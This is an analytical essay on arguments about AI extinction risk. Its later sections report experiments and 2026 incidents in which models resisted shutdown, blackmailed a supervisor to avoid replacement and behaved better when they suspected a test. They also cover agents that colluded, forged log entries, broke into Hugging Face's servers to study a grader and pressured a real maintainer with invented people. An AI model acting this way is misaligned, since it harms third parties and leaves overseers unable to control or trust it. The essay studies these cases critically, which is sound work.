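| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that affects the result | Studying an aircraft without its crew's procedures or air traffic control |
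| Portability | Reusing a method where it doesn't fit | Treating a decision about bail like a decision about a loan |
| Formalism | Replacing a social idea with a formula that misses part of it | Measuring fairness by error rates when people also care how officials reached a decision |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a technology changes the society around it | Predicting traffic around self-driving cars without asking whether they should dominate the roads |
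| Solutionism | Assuming that the problem has a technical solution | Making police facial recognition more accurate when it might be better not to use it |

The off-switch game is a clear case of the framing trap because its single human stands for both the machine's owner and everyone it might harm. Andrus and colleagues advise researchers to work through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. They acknowledge that AI safety considers longer periods and larger effects than neighbouring fields do, but object that it does so through formal models and thought experiments about paperclips, with little study of how particular societies have absorbed particular machines.

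Mueller gives the example of an AI system that can control the weather and whose makers reward it for doing so well. A safety researcher will ask how it might cheat, perhaps by interfering with the thermometers. Mueller objects that this approach hides the question of who may control the weather. One farmer wants rain on the day that another wants to cut hay, and a country that makes its own rain may take it from a neighbour. A machine that followed its instructions perfectly would still wrong somebody. Governments addressed part of this question long before modern AI, in a 1977 treaty that prohibits the hostile use of weather modification.

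The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, extend the point to the whole field in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argue that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe AI should follow.

People who study models can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. The examples concern systems that operate only where people deploy them. Uber's software could only drive a car, and the fraudster's model could only write. A system that could break into computers, copy itself and earn money could do harm in settings where nobody had deployed it. A rule about who may control the weather is also useless if the machine doesn't follow it.

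Tests on a model alone leave out the setting it is used in, so they can't show that it is safe, but they can sometimes show that it would be dangerous in almost any setting. That is the main thing people worried about extinction want to know. Similarly, how many people a virus kills depends partly on vaccines, hospitals and a laboratory's air filters, but biologists still have to study the virus itself to know what filters they need.

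### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through a series of slow steps. Somebody has to turn a capable model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and companies and laws have to adapt. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to respond.

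Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. They argue that nobody will put an untried system in charge of a steel industry. It will first have to work well in less important jobs, where a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail and not be given more control. The paperclip machine would therefore never get control of a factory. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and recover from it, rather than restrict who may have powerful models.

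Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, likewise treats AI as the latest of several dangerous technologies that engineers have learned to manage. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all rely on backup systems, constant monitoring and rules that change as evidence arrives. She proposes a confidential database of near misses like the one pilots use, and independent panels that would audit models and repeat the developers' tests. She regards extinction as a legitimate subject of research. She answers the objection that present methods can't scale up to a superintelligence by arguing that early aircraft inspections were also crude and grew into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures.

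This history supports her only if AI failures are survivable. The aviation industry could learn from crashes because even the worst killed hundreds of people and left others to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would leave no one to investigate. A milder pessimist might expect useful warnings but doubt that people will have decades to act on them, because a software company can send a new model to its existing customers in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that customers will take much longer to trust the model with important decisions.

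Their argument about promotion assumes that a system which behaves well in small jobs will behave well in large ones, but Carlsmith mainly worries about a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. The argument also assumes that companies will take care. Uber's history gives this some support, since the company agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020, less than three years after the crash. But Uber's reputation suffered because everyone could see whose car had killed Herzberg. When a harm is spread over millions of people, or nobody can trace it to one company, a careless company suffers much less.

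### Who gains from the fear

Some critics look at the people and money behind the existential framing. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that warnings about AGI and advertisements for it have much the same effect, because both describe AI as enormously powerful. When OpenAI introduced itself in 2015, it wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. The institute thinks such language makes AGI seem inevitable, as though another company will build it if the first doesn't. This encourages investors to pay for more computing power and governments to leave existing systems unregulated. In the institute's view, fear also encourages an arms race, because it supports the idea that the United States must keep dangerous systems from China.

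The institute adds that talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. People who understand AI begin to speak with authority about fields where they have no experience. Meanwhile, nurses have to push for a say in how AI is used in patient care, and parents have to fight facial recognition in their children's classrooms. The institute cites a paper in *Nature* that claimed an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors in the analysis.

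*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), explains why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. The company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Neither outcome costs the company anything this year, whereas rules on energy use or discrimination would. Everybody opposes extinction, so the topic also looks politically neutral, and a company can present itself as responsible without entering disputes about who should pay and who should benefit.

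Loi and colleagues also describe how these ideas reach politicians. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Carlsmith's report, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich then became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access to politicians, but it doesn't show how anyone used that access.

A motive to exaggerate a danger does not show that the danger is unreal. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The worry about AI also predates AI companies. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Alan Turing in 1950 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. A commercial motive also does not easily explain why some people gave up money to give their warnings. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI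 existential risk*, reports that a co-founder of an AI company attributed Hinton's warnings to the money he could earn from speeches. Nielsen wonders why anyone would give up tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in equity to earn hundreds of thousands.

The warnings of September 2026 don't fit the charge well either. Coxon gave up his unvested equity, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is more likely to attract regulators than customers. Loi and colleagues are right that a company loses nothing if extinction is only discussed, but a ban of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want would end its business.

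The charge is more persuasive about which research gets done and whom the public should trust. Outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about its own models. Nielsen observes that companies do the testing themselves or leave it to organisations that have limited access and want to stay on good terms with the companies. This is a good reason to demand independent tests, regardless of one's views on extinction risk.

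### The TESCREAL bundle

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that ideology leads the research to look in the wrong place. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but Gebru and Torres say they share members, donors and a vision in which technology creates a far better kind of being and spreads it through space. They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that it inspired both the attempt to build AGI and the fear of it. Someone who expects either utopia or extinction will see AGI as the most important subject in the world, and give much less weight to the people whom present systems harm.

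Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) describes a similar "techno-utopian complex" in the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best world has the greatest total well-being). Like Truthdig, Grba objects to Bostrom's definition, under which even a fair and sustainable society would count as a catastrophe if it stopped developing new technology.

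Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose. A system meant to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can specify the tests it must pass. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

The history of an idea can explain why people believe it, but it can't show whether the idea is true. Someone can fear a powerful machine for the reasons Carlsmith gives and still reject transhumanism, space colonies and total utilitarianism. The acronym also groups people who disagree about what to do, from those who want to build AGI as fast as possible to those who want to outlaw it. Gebru and Torres could answer that both camps still treat AGI as what will decide humanity's future. But Gebru and Torres's own engineering argument brings them close to the position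 of Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they would place in the bundle. All four want companies to stop trying to build such a system.

### Collapse by accumulation

Loi and colleagues mention a route to catastrophe that they think longtermists neglect, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with its worst threats. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh generalizes this kind of reasoning into the accumulative hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts it with the usual picture of an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking power, which she calls the decisive hypothesis.

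She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made people distrust all news. Criminals have taken over household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe their governments, and states that can't cooperate drift into regional wars. No AI system planned any of this, and each of the earlier problems looked manageable by itself.

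Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses six a year to disruption and repairs four. After 20 years it has 60 left. A 70-unit shock would then destroy it, though the society could have survived that shock at the start. If it repaired six units a year, it would still survive the shock after 20 years. The hypothesis therefore holds only if damage outpaces repair for a long time.

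If Kasirzadeh is right, the line between AI ethics and AI safety is in the wrong place. On the accumulative hypothesis, surveillance and disinformation can help cause an existential catastrophe. Hinton, by contrast, has said that Gebru's concerns, unlike his own, are not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for combined effects, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced systems, because the decisive hypothesis may be true as well.

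She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But help also spreads through these connections. Scientists in several countries produced vaccines within a year, and no major state collapsed. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can become global, it gives little reason to think one would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

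A second objection is that nobody could predict or track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is that complicated, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. She does not say where the critical threshold lies. Until somebody can estimate it, almost any social harm could count as a step towards extinction, and the hypothesis will be hard to refute or to use in choosing between policies. Her scenario also relies on a vast cyberattack and a series of wars for much of the final destruction, and these would be disasters even in a resilient society.

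### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route that needs no collapse. One of them, David Krueger, also co-wrote ARCHES. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought.
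2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of their roles.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, so the replacement continues even if many people dislike it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Each institution's failure weakens the others, until people can no longer reverse the change.

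Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of demand. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere, and businesses produce for whoever receives it.

People could lose influence even while they grow richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose consumers account for 70% of spending, and their spending grows by 2% a year while the whole economy, driven by AI, grows by 20%. After 20 years they buy almost 50% more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen below 3%. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy, until people struggle to afford food or heating.

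States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to listen to their citizens less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

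Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an idea that destroyed its believers had no one left to spread it. Ideas that spread through machines might not face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

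Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need revenue from them. Aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough either, because each could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They propose to start by measuring it, for example by tracking the share of national income that goes to AI and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which draws a similar path from lost jobs to lost autonomy, also concludes that much of the work lies outside the model, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's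 basic needs.

The argument probably overstates how much institutions serve people because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and younger people care about them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and still taxes its workers, and that pensioners live in societies that depend on their children's labour. These cases can't settle the matter, because no country has yet had a government that needs almost nobody. They do show that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

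It is also unclear who would hold the power that people lose. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners hold it, and humanity as a whole has not lost control, although most people have. The result might be a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if competition forced even the owners to leave their decisions to machines, or if the machines acquired property and influence of their own. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen, but neither follows from the loss of jobs.

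*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and Kasirzadeh's for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The assumption matters more for Kulveit and colleagues, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stalled before it could replace most workers. Existing technology could already cause some of the disruption that Kasirzadeh describes.

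### Obedient machines in many hands

Nielsen accepts that superintelligence could end humanity, but he thinks alignment researchers are wrong about where the danger lies. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that would kill most of humanity. The machine, which has no goals of its own, complies. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found that it had enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The group lacked the skill to use the sarin well, and AI could supply that skill.

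Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems that don't refuse. Nielsen's deeper worry is that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to kill nearly everyone, which a superintelligence would find sooner than people would. He adapts this idea from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen writes that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, so making the system itself safer is not enough.

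The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each group that could destroy civilization has a 0.1% chance of trying in any year, independently of the others, and that any attempt would succeed. With ten such groups, the risk is about 1% a year. With 5,000, it is over 99%. Safeguards that stopped all but 50 of the 5,000 would cut the risk to about 5% a year, which still adds up to roughly an even chance of disaster within 14 years.

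Nielsen therefore thinks much alignment research makes things worse. It makes AI systems pleasant and obedient enough to sell, as training from human feedback did for ChatGPT, and so brings powerful systems closer. Companies will pay for this kind of safety anyway, so one more researcher adds little. Nobody has the same commercial reason to pay for screening orders of synthetic DNA, or for institutions that could govern thousands of powerful actors. He advises people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

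Nielsen's argument depends on a recipe for ruin that may not exist, and he admits that he and a well-informed acquaintance have opposite intuitions about it. Defence can also keep up with attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet cities rarely burn down. Nielsen notes, though, that fire protection in the United States cost about $273 billion in 2014, when fire losses were $55 billion. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, giving many people obedient systems might even make the world safer. Nielsen replies that defence has to work in every domain, and that failure in one could be enough for catastrophe.

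The defenders also need alignment. A government that used AI to detect new viruses would have to trust it, and Nielsen agrees that a safe superintelligence must be an aligned one. He calls alignment a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer, which helps up to a point but isn't enough to win races. The safety researcher Steve Byrnes objects that a single superintelligence may come to dominate the world, in which case almost everything would depend on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replies that companies will still supply plenty of alignment research, and that this research may make such dominance less likely but bring it about sooner if it does happen. He calls the question "genuinely very complicated". His advice is sound if many groups will have superintelligent systems and companies can align them without much outside help. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe,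 the companies' commercial interest in obedient products will not be enough to solve it.

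## Do AI systems pursue goals of their own?

How hard alignment will be depends partly on the kind of mistakes AI systems make. Mueller and other sceptics expect the mistakes to come from badly specified instructions, which engineers will notice and correct. People who fear extinction think training can give a system an unwanted aim that it carries from one setting to another, and that such aims will become harder to detect as systems grow more capable. Experiments can provide evidence on this disagreement if "goal" is used in Dung's thin sense, to mean a pattern in behaviour.

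A single failure, such as a model cheating once on a programming test, is usually consistent with both predictions. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the behaviour stops after a clear instruction and whether it returns later in a different task.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published the best-known experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems, warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and asked them to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models ignored that request in 12, 7 and 1 of their 100 runs. Mueller cites these figures and adds that no such behaviour had appeared in products that customers use. The counts are small, and one run in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between almost zero and about 5%.

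Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade followed this with a study of 13 models, which Thorstad (2026) examines for weaknesses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and nothing indicated that shutdown was more than an interruption. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

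These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to reconcile conflicting orders to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind supports this explanation. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more when told this.

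Developers can put an instruction in the system prompt, a standing text that ranks above anything the user types. If the models were only weighing one order against another, moving the shutdown instruction there should have made them more obedient. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people might govern AI agents, reports that Schlatter and colleagues found that most models became more likely to resist. It concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. It also points out that a model's output does nothing until a surrounding program executes it. Engineers can therefore put the off switch somewhere the output can't reach, although this is harder when the model is good at breaking into computers.

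Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too. But he argues that this is weak evidence about what a model would do if obeying would prevent a catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the study used a single task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction. He is right that the tests fall far short of showing a drive to survive. But they show that a capable model can treat shutdown as an obstacle without such a drive, and that developers who want obedience have to be unusually careful to state that shutdown takes priority over the task.

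### Models that recognise a test

In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs.

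The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% rate is little evidence of how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office. Another of their results is more relevant to whether models have hidden aims. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. This is a correlation, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its choice. Still, the result counts against the claim that models misbehave only because they are playing along with an obviously invented story.

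Good test results are hard to interpret if models behave better when they suspect a test. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, described a training method that reduced o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% on a set of tests built for the purpose. Sceptics could cite this as a clear case of engineers finding and correcting a fault, but an unknown part of the improvement was probably a response to the tests themselves. The trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly more often when the researchers made it less likely to think so.

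### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most informative case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

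According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

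The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete with the permitted flaw. They had found other ways to produce the expected answers, but they believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool the grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, no such grader existed, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

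The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
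| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To get its target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers, and had no time to check its classifications in detail. OpenAI's report gives a slightly different motive, describing the agents as looking for solutions to steal. The difference matters because stealing answers is ordinary cheating, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is an attempt to defeat oversight. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test, not to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

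The behaviour matches only part of what instrumental convergence predicts. Two-thirds of these agents wanted infrastructure or login details that might be useful later, which resembles the resource-seeking Bostrom predicted. But agents also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agreed to stop even though it had a very large budget left. An agent bent on self-preservation would not behave this way, although many of the volunteers thought they had already failed.

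Badly specified instructions only partly explain the attack. The instructions clearly required agents to use the intended flaw and counted anything else as failure. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in anyway. A few held back, and one agent vetoed another's proposal to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulation. An automated search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

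OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI's later review found that similar cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the research model, as did attempts to probe computer systems outside the task. The company had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The ExploitGym instructions were clear, but the rewards in training had led the model to prioritise a good score over the stated rules.

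Both sides can cite this finding. For Mueller, a faulty reward is a faulty specification, and OpenAI now knows about it and can change it. The pessimists emphasize that the habit carried over from one task to another. In May, agents in training had already tried to get around restrictions while working on a spreadsheet and on a task that needed a protein database, neither of which involved hacking. They had also begun to leave notes for one another.

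The history of OpenAI's corrections somewhat favours the pessimists. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. In early July, the company found that agents had taken over an internal server. It replaced the server, which wiped the messages, and fixed the weakness they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to exchange messages, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI had changed the agents' surroundings but had not yet tried retraining them, so this history doesn't show that retraining would have failed.

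The agents tried hard to mislead the automated grader they imagined, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to mislead people. The two reports differ on how far the records can be trusted. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Oversight depends on reliable records, so this is one of the more worrying details of the incident, even though the agents' reason for the tampering sounded harmless.

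### Nineteen actions in a British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem two weeks later in tests of seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. The challenge used simulated networks, but the models had open internet access and the developers' filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

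The overall rate was 8%, but the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares are imprecise measures of each model's tendency to behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Even if each of the other models behaved this way in 5% of its runs, the chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs would be about one in ten.

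AISI admits several mistakes in the set-up. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought that models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction, and it didn't monitor the runs as they happened. But the faulty prompt can't explain everything, since some agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute also can't yet say whether the agents understood that the people were real. If an agent took the volunteer for a character in an exercise, it misjudged where the exercise ended, which is dangerous but different from being willing to deceive real people.

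### From tests to products

Neither incident contradicts the literal wording of Mueller's statement about production. OpenAI never sold its research model, and both organisations had switched off protections that customers' versions have. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Lynch and colleagues said in 2025 that they knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved as it did in their blackmail scenario.

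OpenAI's experiments suggest that the setting makes a large difference. When the company repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its programming product, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They are good evidence that ordinary safeguards work on present models, but even a low rate can produce many incidents. If one run in ten went out of bounds without the safeguards and one in a thousand with them, a company that ran a million equally tempting tasks with the safeguards would still have a thousand incidents. Most customers' tasks are much less tempting, since few of them ask a model to break into anything or give it an impossible goal and days to work on it.

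Second-hand figures suggest that milder misbehaviour is fairly common. According to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 cases of misalignment that METR analysed involved deception, and five of these could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR was examining known cases of misbehaviour, so these counts don't show how often such deception happens.

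Keeping a model out of production also protects other people less than it once did. The models that attacked Hugging Face's production servers were not themselves in production. Companies test and use their most capable models internally for months before release, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Mueller's statement is about the safety of products, but OpenAI never intended to sell the system that caused the harm in July.

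### Careless people or unauthorised goals

Many observers blame the people who ran the tests. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) agrees with Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND, that the systems were still under human control and that their handlers had stopped paying attention. Mitchell, the computer scientist who questions the meaning of AGI, objects to describing the systems as rogue agents that escape and scheme, and writes that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

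Plenty of evidence supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The impossible tasks also mattered a great deal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part. Removing the impossible tasks and shortening the runs would probably have prevented most of what happened.

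Carelessness explains why the agents had the opportunity and part of why they looked for it, but not why so many of them continued after writing that the attack was out of bounds. Vermeer's claim that people were still in control is also hard to accept for the days when OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know they were attacking anyone.

On the other reading, the agents pursued a goal beyond what anyone had authorised. OpenAI seems to lean towards both readings. Its technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test, while its statement of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls them misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The two descriptions are compatible if the agents' working goal was to get a passing score. People had asked them to solve the tasks within certain rules, but training had taught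 them to care about something slightly different, and the difference became visible when the rules conflicted with getting a passing score.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such cases "genie behavior", a name that falls between the two readings. A genie in a story grants a wish as worded, by means that the person who made it would never have accepted. The comparison fits both incidents well, because in neither did an agent invent an ambition unrelated to its task. This gives sceptics some support, but the argument from power-seeking never required such an ambition, and agents that broke into a company to improve their scores were seeking unintended power on a small scale. The incidents lack the long-term side of the argument. The agents were trying to pass a test within hours or days, and nothing in the reports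 suggests that they were planning for anything after it.

Better experiments could further distinguish these readings. If carelessness is the main cause, agents given solvable tasks and explicit limits should almost never cross those limits, even when nobody is watching and a violation would help them. AISI's runs suggest this may not hold, but there are too few of them to settle the question. Developers could also retrain a model without rewarding the cheating they have found, then test it on tasks quite unlike those used in the retraining. Sceptics should expect the behaviour to disappear everywhere. If it disappeared only in situations that looked like tests, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists. The comparison would also have to cover several generations of models, because the pessimists predict that detection will get harder as models become more capable, and two incidents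 in one summer can't show a trend.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigators should examine whether agents would have done something more harmful under other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could read what the research model had written but could not ask it new questions, and by the end of July OpenAI had shut the model down and locked away its copies.

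## Could a more intelligent machine kill everyone?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on its servers and copied some files. An AI system trying to kill everyone would have to do far more, much of it in the physical world. Harmful goals and great intelligence would not be enough if the system had no way to act on those goals.

### The omnipotence objection

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller answers the third fallacy, omnipotence, by arguing that power also depends on things that thinking can't supply. A computer needs electricity, spare parts and money to buy them. To act outside a data centre it needs robots or people, and robots come from factories that depend on mines, power stations and transport. People already own these things and would fight to keep them, probably with the help of their own AI systems.

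*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar point about energy. However clever a machine is, it can't create energy, so it needs an industry to collect it from natural sources and deliver it to the machine. The physics is so well understood that even a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered.

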